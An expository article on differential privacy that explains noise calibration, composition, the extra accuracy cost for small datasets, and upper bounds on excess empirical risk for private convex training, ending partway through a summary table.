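# Differential privacy and dataset size: why small datasets lose more accuracy, and what excess risk bounds cover

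## Differential privacy, empirical risk and the cost in accuracy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of a computation. The computation can be as simple as counting the diabetics in a hospital's files or as complex as training a neural network. The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) set out the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used the method, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

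Noise makes answers less accurate. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, wrote that guaranteeing privacy "incurs a cost in performance", because the algorithm has to leave some uncertainty in its output. How much accuracy is lost depends on the strength of the guarantee, the kind of computation and the number of records.

### The guarantee

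Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own record adds to what an attacker can learn about them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a smoker. An attacker who knows that she smokes learns from a medical study that smoking is associated with lung disease and concludes that she is at high risk. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the attacker would conclude the same if Alice had stayed out of the study.

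Formally, let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The two datasets can swap places, so the inequality holds in both directions. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

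Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not the dataset, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) stress in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*. The inequality also rules out deterministic algorithms, except those that ignore the data, which are useless. If changing one record changes a deterministic algorithm's output, the probability of the old output falls from 1 to 0. The inequality then fails for any finite ε, because e^ε times 0 is still 0.

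The scale of ε is easy to misjudge because ε appears in an exponent. The table assumes δ = 0. Its third column concerns an output that has a 1% chance of occurring without a given person's true record. The last column concerns an attacker who knows every other record and considers two neighbouring datasets equally likely to be the real one.

| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | A 1% chance can become at most | A 50% belief can become at most |
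|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee allows close to full disclosure in the worst case. Even so, deep learning practitioners accept values up to about 10, partly because a smaller ε would reduce accuracy too much, whereas analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database queries, according to *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023).

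The usual advice is to keep the allowance δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. An algorithm that reveals each record with probability δ would expose δn people on average, which is one person per release when n = 1,000 and δ = 1/1,000. Ponomareva and colleagues add that common algorithms with Gaussian noise do not fail this abruptly, because a somewhat looser limit still holds when they exceed the e^ε limit.

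How strong a guarantee a given ε provides depends on two conventions. The first is the definition of neighbouring datasets. Some papers call two datasets neighbours when one has an extra record, others when one record has a different value in each, which keeps n fixed. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement convention. The second is what counts as a record. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that if a person can contribute up to 20 training examples and the guarantee protects single examples at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, the whole person is protected only at ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

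### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most the released quantity can change when one record changes. A count of patients with diabetes has sensitivity 1, whether the hospital has a hundred patients or a million. A total of hospital bills has no finite sensitivity, because one bill could be arbitrarily large, so the analyst first has to clip every bill to some maximum. A higher maximum requires more noise, but setting it too low distorts the total.

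The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. For a quantity f with sensitivity S, the density of the noise at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|/S). Changing one record moves f by at most S, which changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^(ε·S/S) = e^ε, and this proves that the mechanism is private. The noise has standard deviation √2·S/ε, so the diabetes count has a typical error of about 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1.

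The Gaussian mechanism uses the normal distribution instead. It cannot give pure differential privacy, but for ε below 1 a standard deviation of

σ = S·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and refined versions cover larger ε. For a single number this is a poor bargain: at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a count needs Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10.6 against 2.8 for Laplace noise. The advantage appears when the output is a long list of numbers. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes one person can cause across the list, Gaussian noise on the square root of the sum of their squares. If one person can change each of 1,000 counts by 1, those sensitivities are 1,000 and about 32, and at the same ε and δ each count needs noise of about 2,800 under Laplace and 335 under Gaussian. A trained model is a list of d parameters, often millions of them, and the difference between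 d and √d runs through the theory of private training.

### Repeated releases

Each further release from the same records increases the total privacy loss. Under basic composition, the ε's add up and so do the δ's. An analyst who wants ten counts with a total ε of 1 can use ε = 0.1 for each, but each count then has ten times as much noise as a single count released with ε = 1. If the counts cover separate groups of people and neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, that record affects only one group, so the total ε is the largest of the individual ones. Further calculations that use only the noisy outputs don't add to the privacy loss.

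Training a model can involve thousands of releases, one for each noisy update. Simply adding up their ε values would give a total too large to be useful, since ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 add up to 100. A rule called "strong composition" lets the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, in exchange for a little extra δ. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) uses a form of this rule that gives a total of about 6.3 for the same ten thousand steps, with an extra δ of 10⁻⁶.

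### Loss and risk

Trained models need privacy protection because they can contain their training data, sometimes literally. Bassily and colleagues point out that the median of a list of numbers is normally one of the numbers, and the usual description of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, includes exact training records. A model with a single parameter is enough to introduce the terms used to measure how much accuracy is lost by adding this protection.

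Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a patient will return within a month (y = 1) or not (y = −1) from a test score x between −1 and 1. Logistic regression gives the chance of a return as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is the parameter to learn. The loss on one patient is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = ln(1 + e^(−yθx)),

which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The empirical risk of θ is its average loss over the n training records. The population risk is its expected loss on a new patient from the population that supplied them.

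In an example with ten patients, all have x = 1 and seven returned. The empirical risk is lowest, at 0.611, when θ = 0.85 and the model predicts a 70% chance of return. If privacy noise moves the released parameter to 0.20, the predicted chance falls to 55% and the empirical risk rises to 0.658. The difference, 0.047, is the excess empirical risk, which is the private model's empirical risk minus the lowest that any allowed model reaches on the same records.

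Suppose the true rate of return among all such patients is 60%. The lowest possible population risk is then 0.673. The private model's population risk is 0.678, so its excess population risk is 0.005. The non-private model, fitted to a sample in which seven of ten patients happened to return, has a population risk of 0.696 and an excess of 0.023. The noise made the private model worse on its training data but better on new patients. This was luck, since noise that pushed θ up to 1.5 would have made it worse on both, but it shows that performance on training data and performance on new patients are only loosely related when n is small.

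Theorists average excess risk over the random noise, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky draw, and they usually report it for the least favourable dataset. Definitions of excess risk vary. Bassily and colleagues sum the losses, so their figures must be divided by n to compare them with those of most later papers, which average the losses. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) measures excess population risk against the model that non-private training would have produced, rather than the best possible model. By that definition, the clinic's private model has an excess risk of −0.017.

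### The shape of the loss

Theorems about excess risk rest on assumptions about how the loss changes as θ moves. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

ℓ(αθ + (1−α)θ′) ≤ αℓ(θ) + (1−α)ℓ(θ′), for α between 0 and 1.

A convex loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. Logistic loss is convex, but the losses of neural networks generally are not.

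A strongly convex loss also curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount λ:

ℓ(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ) + ℓ′(θ)(θ′ − θ) + (λ/2)(θ′ − θ)².

Strong convexity matters for privacy because the minimum of a steeply curved loss hardly moves when one record changes. Logistic loss flattens out for large θ, so it is not strongly convex, but adding a penalty (λ/2)θ² makes it so. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, changing one record moves the best θ by at most 2/(nλ). This bound is the sensitivity an analyst needs to add noise to the finished model.

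A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if its slope never exceeds L:

|ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′)| ≤ L·|θ − θ′|.

For the clinic's model, L = 1. L limits the size of the gradient that any one record can contribute, which limits how much noise private training needs at each step. Squared error has no such limit unless θ is bounded, and for a neural network the limit may not exist or may be impossible to compute in practice. Practitioners then impose one by clipping each record's gradient.

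Smoothness is the mirror image of strong convexity, a ceiling β on curvature where strong convexity sets a floor:

ℓ(θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ) + ℓ′(θ)(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)(θ′ − θ)².

Logistic loss is β-smooth with β = 1/4. The hinge loss of a support vector machine is not β-smooth for any β, because it has a corner.

### What "cost" refers to

Writers on differential privacy use "utility" for at least three things. Statistical offices usually use it for the error that noise adds to a published number. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021) says the standard measure of utility for a private training algorithm is worst-case excess empirical risk, which concerns training loss. Bombari and Mondelli write that utility typically means performance on new data.

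A claim about small datasets can be true of one of these measures and false of another. The noise in a count does not grow as the dataset shrinks, although it becomes a larger share of the count. Excess training loss does grow, at least in the proved bounds for convex losses. For accuracy on new data, the gap between private and non-private models can widen and then close as the dataset grows. Bombari and Mondelli found this when they trained a small network on increasing numbers of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The non-private model improved quickly at first while the private ones stayed poor, but then it levelled off and the private models caught up. With only a handful of images, even the non-private model would have little accuracy to lose.

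Training accuracy can also exaggerate how much differential privacy harms a model's performance on new data. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, adapted large image models to new tasks with few examples per category. Without privacy, the models generally reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Under strong privacy, their training and test accuracies were about the same. Some of the training accuracy lost to privacy therefore made no difference to accuracy on new images.

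*Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case* (2014) splits a private model's loss on new data into the best achievable training loss, a generalisation error that comes from having only a sample, and a privacy risk. When the privacy risk is no larger than the generalisation error, privacy reduces accuracy only slightly, because a dataset large enough to make the generalisation error small also makes the privacy risk small.

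Researchers generally accept that small datasets lose the most accuracy under differential privacy. Tobaben and colleagues treat it as known that accuracy falls as the data shrink, and Ponomareva and colleagues tell practitioners to ask how much data and computation they need, not whether the method will work. Researchers are less sure how far theory explains this pattern. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) found that almost all the private training methods of its day assumed convex losses and that only a few methods for other losses had proven utility bounds. Bombari and Mondelli observe that once a model has as many parameters as training records, the earlier bounds at an ordinary ε such as 1 guarantee nothing better than a model that always outputs zero. Findings like these have led to the common claim that small datasets lose the most accuracy to differential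 privacy and that theory explains the drop in accuracy only for convex losses and very large training sets.

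## Counts and averages: why small databases lose more

Small datasets lose more accuracy under differential privacy even when the release is a single number. For counts and averages, the extra loss is simple to calculate. The key step is a 2006 observation by Dwork and colleagues that the noise a release needs is "independent of the database and hence of its size".

### Why a large dataset needs just as much noise

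A count needs as much noise to protect a patient in a database of a million people as in a database of a hundred. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe an attack that shows why. The attacker knows that Mr. X is in a medical database and asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. This works on a database of any size, so the noise must always be large enough to hide a difference of one.

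At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise on a count has a standard deviation of 14.1 people, whatever the dataset size n. If half the patients have some condition, 14.1 people is 28% of the count in a dataset of 100, 0.28% in a dataset of 10,000 and 0.0028% in a dataset of a million. The relative error falls as 1/n.

### Privacy noise and sampling error

Analysts often want a proportion instead of a count. If n is public, changing one record moves a proportion by at most 1/n, so its sensitivity is 1/n and its Laplace noise has standard deviation

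√2 / (εn).

Whether that is a lot depends on how much error the proportion already has. If the records are a random sample from a population in which a share p has the condition, the sampling error is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 1/(2√n) when p is near one half. Privacy noise shrinks as 1/n, which is faster than the 1/√n rate for sampling error. Bun (2017), in *A Teaser for Differential Privacy*, calls this "quadratically better". The table shows both errors at ε = 0.1. They are independent, so their variances add, and the fourth column is the square root of the sum.

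| n | Privacy noise | Sampling error | Combined error | Increase due to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 200% |
| 800 | 0.0177 | 0.0177 | 0.0250 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 0.0052 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000014 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.04% |

With 100 records, the published share is very unreliable. Laplace noise exceeds three times its scale about 5% of the time, so a true share of 50% would be published as less than 20% or more than 80% in about one release out of twenty. With 10,000 records, about 5% of releases would still miss by more than 0.3 percentage points, but few readers would notice an error of that size next to the sampling error.

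The two errors are equal when √2/(εn) = 1/(2√n). Solving for n gives

n = 8/ε².

This crossover is 8 records at ε = 1, 800 at ε = 0.1 and 80,000 at ε = 0.01. The combined error equals the sampling error times √(1 + 8/(ε²n)). Privacy therefore adds about 5% to the error when a dataset is ten times the crossover size, and more than triples the error when it is a tenth of the crossover size.

For rare conditions, it takes more records for the privacy noise to fall to the level of the sampling error. The sampling error is smaller when the share is small, while the privacy noise is the same for every share. The two errors are equal when n = 2/(ε²p(1−p)), where n is the number of records and p is the share of people with the condition. For a condition that affects 1% of people, this is about 200 records when ε = 1 and about 20,000 when ε = 0.1.

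A dataset can be too small for any useful answer. *Algorithmic Tool* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, points out that at ε = 1/n the noise on a proportion has standard deviation √2, although the proportion must lie between 0 and 1. This happens for a clinic with ten patients at ε = 0.1. A different noise distribution would not help much, because replacing all n records, one at a time, changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εn). When εn is well below 1, every possible dataset of that size gives nearly the same distribution of outputs.

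The comparison with sampling error makes sense only if the dataset is a sample. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (Kamath and Ullman, 2020) distinguishes between estimating a quantity of the dataset and estimating a quantity of the population behind it. A hospital that reports how many of its own patients have diabetes is estimating a quantity of the dataset. Without privacy it could report the exact number, so all of the error comes from the privacy noise and there is no crossover with sampling error.

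The crossover also depends on someone trusted holding the true records. Nobody holds them in randomised response, a survey method that Warner introduced in 1965. Each person reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise, and the analyst corrects the average for the expected number of false reports. At ε = 0.1, people tell the truth only 52.5% of the time. Bun's formula for the resulting noise gives about 1/(ε√n), which is 0.1 for 10,000 people at this ε, some 70 times the Laplace noise. Small surveys still have the largest errors, but the privacy noise and the sampling error fall at the same rate as the survey grows, so at ε = 0.1 the noise is about 20 times the sampling error whether 100 people respond or a million.

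### Many questions on one budget

Most analysts ask more than one question. Suppose a hospital wants to publish 100 proportions, such as the shares of patients with 100 different conditions, with a total ε of 1. If it divides the budget equally, each proportion gets ε = 0.01, and the crossover rises from 8 records to 80,000. With 10,000 records, the privacy noise in each proportion is 0.014, while the sampling error is at most 0.005. For m proportions that share a total budget of ε equally, the crossover is 8m²/ε² records.

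If the hospital allows a small δ of 10⁻⁶, strong composition lets it use ε = 0.0187 for each proportion, which lowers the crossover to about 23,000 records. Gaussian noise lowers it further, to about 11,000. Both figures grow roughly in proportion to m rather than m².

These growth rates are close to the best possible. The 100 proportions together are the average of a list of 100 numbers per patient, and Kamath and Ullman study such averages for lists of any length d. When each number lies between −1 and 1 and δ is about 1/n, they find that the smallest achievable squared error, for the least favourable population, is

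d/n + d²/(ε²n²),

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. Sampling accounts for the first term and privacy for the second, and the two are equal at about n = d/ε². If δ shrinks very quickly as n grows, the requirement is stricter. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014) shows that private averages of bounded data can then match non-private accuracy only if n is at least about d²/ε².

The number of questions a dataset can support therefore depends on its size. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) describes adding independent noise to each count as a popular and intuitive method. If ε is split equally among m proportions, the noise on each is about m/(εn). For a fixed ε, this noise is as large as the full range of a proportion once m is comparable to n. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases*, put the limit for this method at the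 order of n questions. Vadhan's survey, *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017), shows that allowing a small δ raises the limit to nearly n², or to nearly n if the noise in every answer must be smaller than the sampling error.

Researchers knew of this trade-off before differential privacy was defined. Dwork and colleagues recount that work in 2003–2005 kept the noise below the sampling error by limiting the number of questions to fewer than n. The limit matters because, according to *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis*, answering more than n questions from certain families with errors below the sampling error leads to blatant privacy violations.

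If somewhat larger errors are acceptable, analysts can ask far more questions by giving up independent noise. Bun explains one such algorithm, private multiplicative weights, which Hardt and Rothblum published in 2010. It maintains a public estimate of the whole dataset, which starts out uniform. For each new question, it makes a noisy check of whether the estimate gives nearly the right answer. If so, it releases the estimate's answer at little cost in privacy. Otherwise it releases a noisy version of the true answer and adjusts the estimate. For records of b bits, about b/α² adjustments are enough to bring every answer within α of the truth, and only the adjustments use much of the budget. The resulting error is about

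√(log m) · (b·log(1/δ))^(1/4) / √(εn).

Going from a thousand questions to a million raises the error by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 1,000 under an equal split. But the error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so for a single question it is much larger than with plain Laplace noise. Running time is also an obstacle because it grows with the number of possible records, which doubles with every bit added to a record.

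### How many records a target error requires

An analyst planning a study usually starts from the error they can tolerate. Call it α. Sampling error is below α when n is at least 1/(4α²), and privacy noise on a single proportion is below α when n is at least √2/(αε). The dataset has to be large enough for both, so up to constant factors it needs

n ≈ 1/α² + 1/(αε)

records. The second term is the price of privacy. Halving α doubles it while quadrupling the first term, and halving ε doubles it while leaving the first term alone. The table gives the exact number of records at which the combined error for a share near one half falls to α.

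| Target error α | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 108 | 338 | 2,879 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 2,508 | 3,138 | 15,448 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250,008 | 250,798 | 313,746 |

At ε = 0.1, privacy more than triples the number of records a rough survey needs but adds only 0.3% to the number a very precise one needs. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, nearly all the records are needed because of privacy, and √2/(αε) = 2,828 is close to the total required. When α is small, 1/(αε) overestimates the number of extra records. Because the variances from sampling and privacy noise add, that number never exceeds 8/ε², however small α is.

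The privacy noise added to a proportion depends only on the product of ε and n, so 1,000 records at ε = 0.1 get the same noise as 100 records at ε = 1. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) extends this to any set of counting questions. If a given accuracy requires n* records at ε = 1, it requires about n*/ε at a smaller ε, provided δ is well below 1/n.

The formula assumes data with known limits. Hospital bills have none, and for them privacy costs more. Kamath, Singhal and Ullman (2020), in *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, measure how rare extreme values are by the highest power k for which the average of |x|^k has a known bound. A larger k means fewer extreme values. To estimate a mean within α, they show that

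n ≈ 1/α² + 1/(α^(k/(k−1))·ε)

records are both necessary and sufficient, up to constants.

The exponent comes from clipping. In units where the average of |x|^k is at most 1, clipping values at B shifts the mean by at most about 1/B^(k−1), so B must be about α^(−1/(k−1)) to keep the shift below α. The clipped average has sensitivity of about B/n, so its noise falls below α only when n reaches B/(αε). With this value of B, that is the second term of the formula.

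For bounded data, k can be as large as one likes, so the exponent of 1/α approaches 1 and privacy again requires 1/(αε) records. If only the variance is bounded, k = 2 and privacy requires 1/(α²ε) records. At α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 records instead of 1,000. Sampling error alone requires 10,000 records for every k from 2 upwards. With k = 2, the privacy and sampling requirements both grow as 1/α², so collecting more data doesn't make the privacy noise negligible relative to the sampling error, whereas it does for proportions.

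### Cheap statistics and small cells

Even a small dataset can lose little accuracy to privacy. A clinic that publishes one proportion from 50 records at ε = 1 has privacy noise of 0.028 and sampling error of 0.071. The combined error is 0.076, only 8% more than the sampling error alone. The noise becomes a serious problem if the clinic wants a much smaller ε or many more answers.

The amount of noise also depends on the statistic, and even a complicated one can have low sensitivity. Dwork and colleagues describe a social network in which each record is a possible link between two people, and the statistic is how many links would have to change to split the network into separate pieces. Changing one link moves the answer by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 links, whatever the network's size or structure.

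*Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021), a thesis, applies the same idea to entropy, a measure of how evenly a population is spread over categories. Estimating the entropy of S categories takes on the order of S/log S records even without privacy. With a carefully chosen low-sensitivity statistic, privacy adds only a little more than 1/(αε) records. For a million categories, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is roughly 10 records on top of 72,000, ignoring constants. If the goal is instead to estimate the share of every category, the number of extra records that privacy requires depends heavily on how many categories there are.

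A large dataset can lose as much accuracy as a small one when the published statistics describe small groups. Suppose a health service has a million patients spread evenly over 10,000 clinics, and wants to publish the share with diabetes at each clinic. Every patient belongs to one clinic, so if neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed patient, each clinic's count can use the full ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise on each count is 14.1 patients out of 100, the same as for a separate dataset of 100 patients. The national share, released on its own, would have noise of 0.000014. Computing it from the sum of the 10,000 noisy counts would instead give noise of 0.0014, a hundred times as much.

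If neighbouring datasets differ by a changed record, that change can move a patient from one clinic to another and alter two counts. The sensitivity of the whole table is then 2, regardless of the number of cells. *Algorithmic Tool* includes an exercise on the populations of the 3,143 US counties at ε = 0.1. The expected error is 20 people in each county, and the expected largest error in the table is at most about 180. An error of 20 is 0.002% of a county of a million people but 20% of a county of 100. Census offices that publish detailed tables face this problem on a much larger scale.

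## Upper bounds on excess empirical risk for convex losses

Training a model usually means minimising an average, so one record's influence on the result can shrink as 1/n, just as it does for a proportion. Each record contributes 1/n of the average loss and 1/n of the average gradient, and a smaller contribution takes less noise to hide. For convex losses, theorists have turned this observation into upper bounds on excess empirical risk. The central bound is of order

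LR√(d log(1/δ)) / (εn),

where R is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter values. The factor 1/(εn) also appears in the noise on a proportion, √2/(εn). The product LR is the most by which the average losses of two allowed models can differ, so it sets the scale. The factor √d comes from having to hide each record in d numbers instead of one.

### Noise on the finished model

The most direct method, output perturbation, trains the model as usual and then adds noise to its parameters. The noise must be scaled to the sensitivity of the best θ, and for some convex losses that sensitivity does not shrink with n. Suppose 501 of 1,001 records are 0, the other 500 are 1, and the loss is |θ − x|. The best θ is the median, which is 0. If one record changes from 0 to 1, the median jumps to 1. The same jump occurs with 1,000,001 records if 500,001 are 0 and the rest are 1.

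Strong convexity rules out such jumps, and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² supplies it, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. In the proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues, θ₁ is the minimum before a record changes and θ₂ the minimum afterwards. The original gradient is zero at θ₁, and strong convexity means that its length at θ₂ is at least λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The new gradient is zero at θ₂. Changing one record alters the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so the original gradient at θ₂ cannot be longer than 2L/n. Therefore

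‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

In *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) prove the same limit for every strongly convex loss with Lipschitz constant L. They also show that some losses reach half of this limit, so it can be lowered by at most a factor of two.

The clinic's one-parameter model has L = 1. With λ = 0.1, the best θ for its ten patients is 0.58 and the sensitivity limit is 2. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, nearly five times θ. With 1,000 patients and the same 70% return rate, the standard deviation is 0.028.

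With d parameters and pure differential privacy, the noise vector has an average length of 2Ld/(λεn). Moving the parameters by some distance raises the loss by at most L times that distance, so the average excess risk is at most 2L²d/(λεn). If the loss is smooth, a small shift from its minimum raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance, so the excess risk falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

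These bounds apply to the loss including the penalty. If the analyst adds the penalty only for privacy, it pulls the model away from the parameters that fit the data best, which can raise the average loss by up to λR²/2. A larger λ reduces the noise but increases this extra loss. Lowy and Razaviyayn choose λ to balance the two and obtain an excess risk of order LR√(d/(εn)) under pure differential privacy. Doubling the dataset reduces this bound by only 29%. For smooth losses and a small δ, *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization Revisited* (Wang, Ye and Xu, 2018) gives a rate of (√d/(εn))^(2/3) for output perturbation, which falls by 37% when n doubles.

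### Noise in the objective

Objective perturbation, which Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed in 2008, adds the noise before training. The analyst draws a random vector b and minimises

average loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (b·θ)/n.

The last term tilts the objective in a random direction. The size of b depends mainly on ε and d, so the tilt shrinks as 1/n.

The privacy proof starts from the released θ. For any given dataset, exactly one value of b would have made that θ the minimum. If one record changes, the required b moves by at most 2L, and b has a wide enough distribution to hide a move of that size. Changing a record also alters the curvature of the objective slightly, and this uses up part of the privacy budget. What remains for the noise is

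ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + β/(λn)),

where β is the smoothness constant of the loss, 1/4 for logistic regression.

The correction is largest for small datasets. At ε = 1 and λ = 0.01, it uses 0.05 of the privacy budget with 1,000 records and 0.45 with 100. With 20 records it would use more than the whole budget, so the algorithm instead sets aside half the budget for the noise and raises the total penalty from 0.01 to 0.044.

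Objective perturbation usually loses less accuracy than output perturbation. The random linear term it adds moves the minimum far only in directions where the objective is nearly flat, and moving in those directions raises the objective only slightly. Output perturbation adds as much noise in steep directions as in flat ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues' excess risk bounds for the two methods differ by a factor of (β + λ)/(2λ), which is 13 for logistic regression with λ = 0.01. Objective perturbation was also generally more accurate in their experiments on demographic and benchmark data.

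They also work out how many records a private model needs to come within α of some comparison model θ₀ on new data. For logistic regression with objective perturbation, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is about

‖θ₀‖²/α² + (‖θ₀‖² + d‖θ₀‖)/(αε).

This has the same form as the 1/α² + 1/(αε) records needed to estimate a proportion, except that the privacy term grows with the number of parameters.

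The privacy proof for objective perturbation requires a loss with bounded curvature, which excludes the hinge loss of a support vector machine. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest smoothing the corner of the hinge. Bassily and colleagues (2014) show that, for losses with corners, this approach can leave an excess risk of order √d/(ε√n), so it loses the 1/n rate. Objective perturbation also needs the exact minimum of the tilted objective, which Wang and colleagues note often can't be computed in practice.

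### Noisy gradient descent

Noisy gradient descent needs neither a smooth loss nor an exact minimum. Nikolov (2020), in the University of Toronto lecture notes *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derives its excess risk in a few steps. The algorithm starts at any allowed point and repeats the following T times:

1. Compute the average gradient over all n records.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each of its d coordinates.
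3. Move the parameters by η times the noisy gradient, in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, go to the nearest point inside it.

It then releases the average of the points at which it computed gradients.

**The noise.** Each record's gradient has length at most L, so replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. The algorithm uses T such gradients, and under strong composition the standard deviation of the noise has to grow only as √T. A sufficient variance is

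σ² = 8L²T log(1/δ) / (n²ε²).

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) uses this value for ε up to 1 and δ up to 1/n², in a version that estimates each gradient from a random batch of records.

**The optimisation bound.** Let F be the average loss, θ* the best allowed point and G_t the noisy gradient at step t. After one step, the squared distance to θ* satisfies

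‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η G_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²‖G_t‖².

This is an inequality because returning to the allowed set never moves the point farther from θ*. The noise has mean zero, so G_t·(θ_t − θ*) has the same expected value as it would with the true gradient. By convexity, that value is at least F(θ_t) − F(θ*), the current excess risk.

Let B² be a cap on the expected value of ‖G_t‖². The squared distance starts at R² or less and never falls below zero. Adding up the inequalities for all T steps and dividing by 2ηT therefore gives

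average excess risk over the T points ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηB²/2.

Convexity also implies that the loss at the averaged point is at most the average loss over the T points. The step size η = R/(B√T) minimizes the bound, which becomes RB/√T.

**Substitution.** The true gradient contributes at most L² to B² and the noise contributes dσ². With σ² from above,

RB/√T ≤ LR/√T + LR√(8d log(1/δ)) / (εn).

The term LR/√T is optimisation error, which is present even without privacy and approaches zero as T grows. The privacy term does not depend on T, because more steps require more noise in each step, but that noise averages out over more steps, and the two effects cancel.

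**The number of steps.** The two terms are equal when

T = ε²n² / (8d log(1/δ)).

At this T, RB/√T is 4LR√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), which is the central bound with a constant of 4. For a model with ten parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm takes 9 steps with 100 records, about 900 with 1,000 and about 90,000 with 10,000. With this choice of T, the noise in each step is typically as large as the largest gradient the loss allows. More steps take more computing time but do not weaken the bound, provided the analyst resets the noise and the step size for the new T.

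### Strong convexity, pure privacy and the effect of more data

If the loss is strongly convex, noisy gradient descent can use steps that shrink as 1/(λt). Its excess risk is then of order B²/(λT), apart from a logarithmic factor that later work removed. Substituting B² as before and taking enough steps leaves

L²d log(1/δ) / (λε²n²).

When the task is to average n numbers between 0 and 1 privately, the expected excess risk is inversely proportional to the square of n. The exact average minimises the loss ½(θ − x)² over the numbers, and a private average differs from it by about √2/(εn). The expected excess risk is half the mean squared difference, or 1/(εn)². At ε = 1, that is 0.0001 with 100 records and 0.000025 with 200.

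Strong convexity helps less on small datasets. The strongly convex bound is lower than the general one only if λ is above roughly (L/R)·√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), and this threshold rises as n falls. Bassily and colleagues point out that λ cannot exceed 2L/R, so for a small enough dataset the strongly convex bound is no lower than the general one.

The derivation for noisy gradient descent relies on strong composition, which requires δ to be positive. For pure differential privacy, Bassily and colleagues use the exponential mechanism, which draws θ at random from the allowed set with a density proportional to

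exp(−εnF(θ)/(2LR)).

The lower a model's average loss, the more likely the exponential mechanism is to choose it, and this effect strengthens as n grows. The excess risk is of order LRd/(εn). For strongly convex losses, the algorithm first uses half the privacy budget on output perturbation to find a small region that almost certainly contains the best θ, then runs the exponential mechanism inside that region. This restores the 1/n² rate, but the running time can grow as the ninth power of d, according to Lowy and Razaviyayn.

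The table shows how the four rates respond to more records or more parameters, with L, R, λ, ε and δ held fixed.

| Loss | Guarantee | Excess empirical risk, up to constants | When n doubles | When d doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (ε, δ) | LR√(d log(1/δ))/(εn) | Halves | Rises by 41% |
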